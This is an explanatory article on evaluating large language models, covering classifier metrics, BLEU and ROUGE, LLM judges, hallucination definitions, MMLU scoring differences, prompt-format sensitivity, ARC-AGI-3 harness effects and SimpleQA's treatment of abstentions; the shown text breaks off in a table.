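# Evaluating large language models: hallucination, free-form output and language models as judges

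## How language models are scored, and why classifier methods fall short

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. The same model can translate a letter, answer a medical question or write a computer program, depending on the prompt, which is the request and any instructions that come with it. Developers, buyers and regulators usually use benchmarks to measure how well a model does such things. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a procedure for turning the model's responses into a score.

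The scoring procedure tends to be harder to get right than the collection of questions. The model answers in its own words (free-form output), so someone has to decide whether the answer is right, and a wrong answer can still be fluent and confident. Researchers call a plausible statement a hallucination if it is false or if the model's source material does not support it. People take a long time to read thousands of answers, so evaluators now give much of this work to a second language model, called the judge.

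Most of the vocabulary of evaluation is older than large language models. It comes from classifiers, which are programs that sort items into a fixed list of categories, and it works very well for them.

### A spam filter

A spam filter gives every incoming email one of two labels, spam or not spam. To test one, an engineer gathers 1,000 emails that played no part in building the filter, has people label them, and compares the two sets of labels. Suppose that 100 of the emails are spam, and that the filter flags 90 emails, 80 of them correctly. A confusion table holds the four possible outcomes:

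| | Filter says spam | Filter says not spam |
|---|---|---|
| Really spam | 80 | 20 |
| Really not spam | 10 | 890 |

Accuracy is the share of emails with the right label: (80 + 890) / 1,000, or 97%. That sounds better than it is. A filter that never flagged anything would get 90%, because 900 of the emails are legitimate. Precision is the share of flagged emails that really are spam, 80/90 or 89%. Recall is the share of the spam that the filter flagged, 80/100 or 80%. F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean:

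F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.889 × 0.80 / (0.889 + 0.80) = 0.84

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A filter that flagged all 1,000 emails would have perfect recall and a precision of 10%. Its F1 would be 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.55.

All of this depends on three conditions that are easy to overlook because a spam filter meets them so well. The list of labels is fixed. Each email has one right label, though people occasionally disagree about newsletters. And the test emails resemble future emails, so 80% recall on the test is a fair estimate of recall in use.

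### The same sums with a language model

A language model asked for the capital of Australia may reply "Canberra", "It's Canberra", or "Canberra, although many people guess Sydney". All three are right, but a program that requires the whole reply to match "Canberra" accepts only the first. String matching can therefore score a model far too low. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared string matching with human grading for five question-answering systems. One GPT-3.5 model scored 50.7% by matching and 70.3% by human grading. Under human grading, that model also rose from last place to third, and GPT-4 overtook Bing Chat for first.

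A spam filter takes only an email as input, but a language model also needs a prompt, and the wording of the prompt changes the score. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), models given minimal prompts often did no better than chance on tasks they handled more consistently with full instructions. These were classification tasks with a fixed list of labels, so the problem is not limited to free-form output. A score depends on both the model and the set-up, and there is little guidance on choosing the set-up. For this reason, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) call the evaluation of language models "largely pre-scientific" in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*.

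Unlike a spam filter, which does one job, a general model does hundreds, and benchmarks often combine several abilities into one score. A model with 90% on arithmetic and 50% on law has the same average as a model with 70% on both, so the average doesn't show a difference that would matter to a law firm. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 61.2% tested a composite ability, such as "agentic capabilities", which include recognising what a user intends and producing output in a set format. The reviewers recommend measuring such components separately.

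Test scores also predict performance in use less reliably for language models. The engineer with the spam filter knows which emails went into building it and can keep the test emails separate. Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, and outsiders seldom know exactly what it contains. If it included the test questions and their answers, a high score may reflect memorization. This is more likely when a benchmark reuses old questions, and 42.6% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reused data from existing benchmarks.

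Even a question that no model has seen before may poorly represent the work people want done. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it will do with large, awkward numbers. Of the reviewed benchmarks, 12.3% consisted entirely of items taken from whatever data was readily available, and a further 27.0% included some such items. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks.

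A language model can give an answer that doesn't fit any cell of the confusion table. Asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, a model might reply that Haruki Murakami won it for novels about alienation and surrealism. The winner was Jon Fosse, but Murakami does write such novels, so the reply contains one false claim and one true one. The model might also abstain and say "I don't know". Some spam filters have a third label, "unsure", but the engineer defines that label and decides how to handle it beforehand. For a language model, the evaluator has to choose whether an abstention counts as an error, a lesser error or nothing, and that choice can change how models rank.

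### Counting shared words

Researchers in machine translation ran into the problem of many wordings long before chatbots. Their solution was to have people write reference translations and then count how many words the machine's version shared with them. The best-known count is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *BLEU* (2002). It works on n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, a program finds the share of the machine's n-grams that also occur in a reference; call these shares p1 to p4. Repetition earns nothing extra. The output "the the the the the the the" consists entirely of a word in "The cat is on the mat", but the reference has only two of them, so p1 is 2/7. The formula is then:

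BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty. For an output of c words and a reference of r words, it equals 1 if c > r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. The penalty prevents a fragment such as "of the" from scoring well merely because both words are in the reference.

ROUGE does a similar job for summaries. Lin, who presented it in *ROUGE* (2004), leaned towards recall: in its simplest form, ROUGE-1, the score is the share of the reference's words that turn up in the summary. (Later papers often report an F1 version.)

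Neither count involves meaning. If the reference is "The drug reduced deaths among older patients", the candidate "The drug increased deaths among older patients" is false, and the candidate "Mortality fell in elderly people who took the medicine" is a true paraphrase.

| Candidate | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | BLEU | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
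| True paraphrase | 1/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0 | 0.14 |

The false sentence differs from the reference by one word, and the paraphrase shares only "the" with it.

This is a little unfair to BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues designed for comparing whole systems over a large body of text. They warned in a footnote that scores for single sentences would often depart from human judgment. When they scored three commercial translation programs and two human translators on Chinese news, BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of native English speakers and at 0.96 with those of native Chinese speakers living in the United States. But those correlations rest on only five data points, and the two humans scored far above the three machines, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

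Later evidence was much less favorable to BLEU. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers. Reiter borrowed a threshold from medical research, treating 0.70 as the minimum correlation for BLEU to be a usable substitute for human evaluation. Comparisons of whole translation systems were the only category in which most correlations reached that threshold. Even in that category, correlations for news translation between English and German ranged from −0.43 to 0.90 over ten years of the same annual workshop.

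Automatic metrics do worse on single sentences. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) tested 21 metrics on 2,460 machine-written sentences about restaurants and hotels, and none reached even a moderate correlation with human ratings. The metrics were somewhat better at identifying very bad sentences, which makes them modestly useful.

The best evidence on truth in particular comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), in which trained annotators checked machine summaries of 500 BBC articles. ROUGE-1 correlated at about 0.20 with whether the article supported the summary and at about 0.13 with whether the summary was true. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary said that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith"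 had become mayor, although no such leader existed and the election had not happened. That summary scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, higher than the 38.4 average of the best system in the study.

### Exact match, human raters and judges

Exact match is still by far the most common method. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used it at least in part. It suits questions that force a short answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses a typical procedure for multiple-choice tests. A program searches the response for a letter and compares it with the answer key, marking the response wrong if it finds no letter. For mathematics, the program removes spaces, commas and dollar signs before comparing answers. If they still don't match, a language model decides whether they are equivalent.

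The second stage is there because rules reject so many good answers. A checker that labels answers "right" or "wrong" is itself a classifier, so precision and recall apply to it without any strain. In *StudyBench* (2026), a rule-based checker accepted 739 of 6,720 attempts at olympiad-style sub-problems. A language model then went through the rejects and accepted another 1,753 as equivalent to the reference answer. If the model was right, the rules had a recall of 739/2,492, about 30%. (The reported precision of 1 means little, since the calculation assumed that every answer the rules accepted was correct.)

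*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of answer-checking programs, reports that rule-based checkers have a precision of at least 0.99 in mathematics and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. On general-science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. So a low score under exact match may reflect a model's notation as much as its knowledge. Checkers also occasionally accept wrong answers. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

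Human raters can recognise a paraphrase, and researchers use their judgements as the standard for testing other scoring methods. But human raters are slow and expensive, and only 13.0% of the reviewed benchmarks used them. They also disagree with one another. Novikova and colleagues had three crowd workers score each sentence and found a standard coefficient of agreement of 0.45, which they describe as moderate. Scores can also depend on who the raters are. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) gave the same news summaries to experts and to crowd workers. For one summary, the experts' average mark for coherence was 2.0 and the crowd workers' was 4.0.

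The judge is the newest option, and 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review, which covered papers up to 2024, used one. An evaluator writes a prompt containing the question, the response and some criteria, and a capable model returns a verdict. In pointwise judging, the judge gives a single response a score or a pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt that tells the judge to reason step by step and then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two responses, and in listwise judging it ranks several at once.

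Pairwise judging avoids having to define what a score such as 7 means, but it cannot show whether the winning response is good, since both may be wrong. When the absolute level of quality matters, as in marking a student's work, *RealMath-Eval* (2026) argues for pointwise scores. Neither method removes the judge's biases. In pairwise judging, for example, the judge may favor whichever response comes first, so evaluators usually run each pair in both orders.

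Either kind of judge can work with or without a reference answer. Without one, the judge has to supply the facts itself, and it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model it is grading. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that adding a reference brought both kinds of judge closer to human preferences. When the reference is a short factual answer, the judge only has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing, and judges are very good at that. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a GPT-5 judge given the reference answer agreed with rule-based grading on 99.31% of 70,431 responses to exam questions. These were easy cases, because the correct answer was an integer and the rules had already found a final answer in the response, so the agreement is weak evidence of how well the judge would grade an essay.

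### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

A grader needs to know what counts as an error, and the definition of hallucination is less settled than everyday use of the word suggests. In machine translation, it first meant output unrelated to the source text. In summarisation, it came to mean anything the source document did not support. When models began answering questions without a source document, the term widened again to include false statements. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and shows how the definitions can conflict. Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. If the model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, its answer is true but contradicts the text it was supposed to use.

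Two narrower terms distinguish these senses. Factuality means that a statement is true, whatever any document says. Faithfulness means that the document in the prompt supports the statement. Suppose a news article misprints the size of a drug trial as 400 patients when there were 300. A summary that repeats 400 is faithful but not factual, and one that corrects the number to 300 is factual but not faithful.

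Checking summaries against the source article instead of against the facts can reverse a result. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if all three annotators marked at least one word in it that the article did not support. By that rule, the best model hallucinated in 73.1% of its summaries, and the BBC journalists who wrote the reference summaries did so in 76.9% of theirs. The journalists had added things they knew about the story that were not in the article, whereas over 90% of what the models added from outside the article was wrong.

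Liu and colleagues propose defining hallucination against a reference world, such as a document, a database or the real world at some date. The evaluator first specifies that world and a rule for which source prevails when sources conflict, then splits the output into separate claims. The output hallucinates if at least one claim is false in that world. A claim whose truth the evaluator cannot determine does not count as a hallucination. The scheme is sensible, but benchmarks already in use follow many different rules. Some score the whole response, and others score each claim or phrase. Belikova and Rykov (2026), who compare such benchmarks in *Mycelium*, conclude that their headline scores are not directly comparable, even when they share a name. Hallucination rates are not directly comparable either, because a rate may be a share of responses, of claims or of attempted answers.

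### Reliability and validity

With a clear definition and a grader in place, we still need to know whether the scores are reliable and whether they are valid. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, so a judge that marks an essay 7 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday is unreliable. A measurement is valid if it captures what it is supposed to. A judge that gives 7 to every long essay and 4 to every short one is reliable, but its scores are not a valid measure of quality because they depend only on length.

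Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, readers cannot easily tell whether a two-point lead would recur in a second run.

Validity is harder to show, because researchers cannot measure "reasoning" or "safety" directly and have to collect indirect evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two kinds of evidence, drawn from the theory of psychological testing. Scores on several tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). Of the reviewed papers, 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

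A judge that gives consistent verdicts can still miss changes that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence, using pairs of sentences that differed by a small edit. Some edits changed only the style. Others widened the claim or removed a hedge, and human annotators confirmed that these made the claim stronger. At comparable settings, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

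## MMLU: one test, several scores

MMLU is a multiple-choice test that almost every developer has quoted when releasing a model. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* and chose the format because free-form text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate". Multiple choice seems to avoid most of these problems, because the model only has to pick a letter, but the same model can still score 49% or 64% on MMLU depending on the software that runs the test.

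MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Crowd workers scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90%, though they had to guess some of the exam results they used for that estimate. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% overall, with 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry.

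The usual prompt names the subject, gives five solved questions as examples, and ends with the new question followed by "Answer:". The evaluator still has to get an answer letter from the model.

### Three ways to read an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. An evaluator can therefore inspect the probabilities or let the model write.

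The original MMLU code compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. It ignores all other tokens, so a model whose most probable next token is "Zygote" still gets the point if the correct letter is more probable than the other three.

HELM, an evaluation framework from Stanford, has the model generate text and checks whether it is the letter of the correct answer. An output such as "Zygote" scores zero.

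A third method compares the probabilities of the full options, such as "A. It damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism". The program adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

score = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)

Each token's probability depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Long options tend to lose because every extra token lowers the sum of the log probabilities, so some evaluators divide the sum by the number of tokens, which can change the answer. Suppose one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has six tokens with a probability of 0.7 each. The short option wins on total probability, 0.25 to 0.12, but the long one wins if the scores are divided by length.

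In 2023 these differences caused a public puzzle. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, and users noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. The leaderboard relied on a harness (software that prompts a model and reads its answers during a test) from the research lab EleutherAI, and this harness compared full options. Meta had adapted the original code, which compares letters. For Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the company's staff ran eight models through all three implementations. Six of them show the pattern:

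| Model | Letters (original) | Generated text (HELM) | Full options (EleutherAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B lost 15 points under the full-option method, while Falcon-40B lost only 3 and moved from third place to first. The two weakest models, which scored close to chance under the original code, gained 7 and 10 points. No fixed correction would therefore convert one kind of MMLU score into another. The prompts also differed slightly. EleutherAI's left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:", so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the reading method. EleutherAI's contributors later rewrote their MMLU code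 to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

Comparing probabilities has become less practical since then, because many companies no longer reveal them. For *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) therefore retested 25 models with a standard prompt and scored the letter each model generated. They had to make exceptions to the prompt, such as adding "Answer with only a single letter" for Claude 3, which otherwise replied in full sentences.

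Their scores differed from the developers' published scores by up to 5 points. All eight proprietary models scored lower than published: GPT-4 got 82.4% instead of 86.4%, and Claude 2.1 got 73.5% instead of 78.5%. Of the 17 models with public weights, 16 came within 2 points of their published scores. Developers had also compared scores obtained by different methods. Google compared Gemini Ultra's 90.0% with GPT-4's published 86.4%, but Gemini Ultra had used a more elaborate prompting method. With the ordinary five examples, it scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4.

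### Colons, spaces and capitals

Much smaller changes can also affect scores. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the instructions and worked examples the same and varied only the prompt's layout: the punctuation after a label, spaces, line breaks, capitals and the numbering of options. They tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, and defined the spread as the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

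With ten random formats per task, the median spread across the open models was 7.5 points. Some tasks had spreads above 70. These are among the largest effects of a single change:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Add a space after "Passage::" and "Answer::" | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Remove the space after "input::" and "output::" | 41.8% | 61.6% |
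| Write "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |

Each row is a different task. Adding a space helped in one and removing it helped in another, so a developer can't simply learn which formats are good. Formats that worked well for one model also often didn't work well for another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a second format about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a significance test on a single format would not have revealed the problem.

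Testing hundreds of formats in full would take a lot of computation, so Sclar and colleagues wrote a program, FormatSpread, that estimates each format's accuracy from small batches of questions and tracks the uncertainty of each estimate. In each round, it draws a plausible accuracy for every format based on these estimates, tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch, and updates that format's estimate. It uses half of its tests to find the best format this way and half to find the worst. Across 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median gap between the best and worst formats of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

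The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so it can't shrink as more formats are tested. Scores from two sensible formats will usually differ by much less. Still, the recommendation to publish a range of scores instead of a single one seems right, especially when comparing models with similar scores.

### The grader's share of the blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from the grading. They tested four small open models and three commercial ones from OpenAI and Google on six benchmarks, which did not include MMLU. For each benchmark they used 12 prompt templates written by GPT-4o. Some multiple-choice templates labeled the options with letters and others with numbers, and some asked for a reply in a fixed format, such as "Option [choice]".

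They graded the open models' multiple-choice answers in two ways. One compared the probabilities of the options. The other let the model write a reply, and a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, used the question and the correct answer to decide whether the reply matched.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ran from 25% to 90% across the templates when the program compared probabilities. The standard deviation was 28 points. With the judge it was half a point. The order of the models became steadier as well. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation:

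| Benchmark | Probabilities | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The order of the four models still changed a good deal on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. With the three commercial models included, the judge's figure rises to 0.90, but an order is easier to preserve when the models differ more in ability. A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent gave a correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge.

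Three students checked 3,600 of the answers by hand, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. By the students' verdicts, only 73% of the questions got the same result under all 12 templates, and only 52% did on GPQA Diamond, so the models did change their answers when the prompt changed. The gains and losses mostly canceled out in the average, so these changes matter less to someone ranking models than to someone who needs a particular answer.

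The grading method probably explains a good part of the FormatSpread result. Sclar and colleagues never used a judge, but in their data a single change of format moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases under strict text matching, and in only 11% when they compared probabilities. Hua and colleagues also tried an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and its standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2 with a judge, so newer models are not the whole explanation. But neither team ran the 53 FormatSpread tasks with a judge, and a search through 320 formats may find failures that 12 templates miss.

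### Taking the options away

Even when a model's answer letter is read perfectly, the score has a weakness, because the options themselves contain clues to the right answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer without seeing the question. It got 39% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it got 41%, where guessing gets 10%. GPT-4 Turbo had written many of MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, and they evidently differ from the right ones in ways a model can learn.

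Without that training, the same model got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may not use such clues. The 41% measures how much the options reveal about the answer, but not how many points these clues add to any published score.

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as an alternative. The model gets only the question and responds in its own words, and a second model checks whether the response means the same as the reference answer.

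To compare grading methods they used Scott's π, which, like Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

π = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they pass answers overall. If two graders agree on 90% of answers and each passes half of them, Pe is 0.5 and π is 0.8. If each passes 90% instead, Pe rises to 0.82 and π falls to 0.44.

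On the hardest MATH problems, where a rule-based checker could supply the correct verdicts, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | π |
|---|---|
| Show only the question, then pick the most probable option | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Ask about each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching against the reference | 0.97 |
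| DeepSeek-V3 matching against the reference | 0.98 |

A very small model with the answer key beat a far larger one without it. In 85% of the errors in ordinary multiple choice, the model passed a question that it couldn't answer on its own.

MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond have answers in ordinary language, so Chandak and colleagues relied on human graders for both. The graders and the models judged whether responses matched the reference answers on 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions. Recent large models agreed with a human about as closely as two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B did nearly as well. Because the humans also worked from the reference answers, the study shows that models can apply an answer key, but not that the key is correct.

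Switching from multiple choice to free-form answers changed the ranking of several models and made the tests harder. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by over 20%, and the best model in the study scored 60%. The free-form tests cost no more to run, because models write longer replies to multiple-choice questions.

Answer matching doesn't suit every question. "Which of the following is true?" makes no sense without the options, and other questions have several good answers. Removing such questions left less than half of the two datasets, with a larger share of science and mathematics than before. The study also didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

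### The same questions in other words

MMLU has been online since 2020, so models may have learned its questions from the web. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 of its questions and found that 13.8% closely overlapped with pages that also contained the correct answer. They then had GPT-4o reword about 100 other questions from six subjects. For each question, it wrote a paraphrase and an indirect version that described people or things instead of naming them.

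Six models averaged 61.5% accuracy on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Qwen3-235B fell from 83.3% on the originals to 69.8% on the paraphrases, and Llama 3.3 70B from 77.1% to 63.5%. A model relying only on subject knowledge should have done equally well on all three versions, so the drop is consistent with memorization.

This is fairly weak evidence, though. A paraphrase can be vaguer or harder than the original, and GPT-4o, which wrote the indirect versions, was one of two models that did better on them. With only about 100 questions, each model's score has a standard error of up to 5 points. The paper also gives two averages for the original questions, 61.5% in its results by model and 66.0% in its results by subject, so the drop on the indirect versions is either 7 or 11.5 points.

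DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that the old problem of reading models' answers had returned. This strong reasoning model got only 29.2% on the original questions and exactly 0% on another of the paper's tests, which asked models to fill in a missing word. The other five models got between 50% and 62% on that test. Reddy and Karmakar attribute DeepSeek-R1's results to an unusual kind of memorization, but it seems at least as likely that a program failed to find the answers in the model's output.

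### Averaging the subjects

With every answer graded, there is one more choice to make. MMLU's subjects have different numbers of questions, and the evaluator can either pool all the questions or average the subject scores. Hendrycks and colleagues pooled them. Here is an invented test with three subjects, one of them much larger than the others:

| Subject | Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
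| Law | 1,500 | 60% | 56% |
| Chemistry | 100 | 50% | 60% |
| Algebra | 100 | 40% | 50% |
| All questions pooled | 1,700 | **58.2%** | 55.9% |
| Average of the three subjects | | 50.0% | **55.3%** |

Model A answers 990 of the 1,700 questions correctly (900 + 50 + 40), and Model B answers 950 (840 + 60 + 50). Model A therefore scores higher when every question counts equally, but Model B scores higher when every subject counts equally. Both calculations are correct, but each has a drawback. Pooling the questions gives law 15 times the weight of chemistry, perhaps only because many free practice questions were available for law. Averaging the subjects gives the score on 100 algebra questions, which has a larger random error, the same weight as the score on 1,500 law questions.

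Some evaluators leave out subjects. HELM Lite, another Stanford leaderboard, used only five of the 57, including abstract algebra and US foreign policy. Mai and Liang warn that its MMLU scores often differ from those on the full test.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

The choice of harness can matter even more when a model has to act over many steps. The clearest recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Players get no instructions and have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions they need compared with people.

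In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch post, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that score but also reports 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness. Both scores come from games that ARC Prize keeps off the public web.

The standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface, which lets a model write notes to itself and keep them throughout a game. The other harness, Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when a conversation gets too long, it replaces the history with a condensed version (compaction).

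OpenAI had described the effect of these features about five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After each move, the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and kept only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

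The two headline scores for Astra also came from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize published the full set:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Extra reasoning raised scores a lot in the standard harness but hardly at all in the other. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences of a point or two in the right-hand column mean little. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's embargoed draft had listed 98.6% instead of 99.9%, one of several launch figures that changed.

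The plain harness was a reasonable choice because people can write so much of a solution into a harness that the score reflects their intelligence instead of the model's. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This concern hardly applies to Provider Adapter, because its memory features are general and OpenAI also uses them in its products. For a company that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's own software, 99.9% is probably the more relevant score. The standard harness is better for comparing developers on equal terms, although it can still hurt some models more than others.

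Mixing the two kinds of score is harder to defend. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's harness. The 7.8% came from the official harness and was the score that had prompted OpenAI to look for faults in it. With the official harness for both models, Astra scores 62.7% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now intends to publish both kinds of score on its leaderboard and label the harness used for each.

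## SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience: scoring wrong answers against "I don't know"

On MMLU, a model that doesn't know the answer should guess, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. Guessing does no harm in an exam, but someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose is usually better off with "I don't know" than with a wrong number. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both count wrong answers and abstentions separately, so an evaluator can penalize wrong answers more than abstentions.

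### SimpleQA

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). It has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human trainers wrote the questions, each of which had to have a single answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" would fail, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right. The question has to ask which city or which company. A trainer could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong. A second trainer then answered it independently, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed.

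As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, and 944 of the answers matched. Wei and colleagues read the 56 mismatches and traced 28 of them to faults in the data, so about 3% of the benchmark is probably wrong or ambiguous. For instance, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, but only one year counted as correct.

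A judge compares each response with the reference answer and gives it one of three grades. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | Weghorst, plus an unsure guess that van Dijk scored too |
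| Not attempted | Doesn't give the whole reference answer, but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the judge about two.

To rank models on one number, they use an F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of attempted questions. With C correct answers, A attempts and N questions, this simplifies to:

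F = 2C / (N + A)

An extra attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. So a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than F/2. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, which means that it would gain from any guess with more than about a 19% chance. Wei and colleagues point out that the F-score encourages guessing, and they suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead. The last column below does this with a penalty of one point:

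| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
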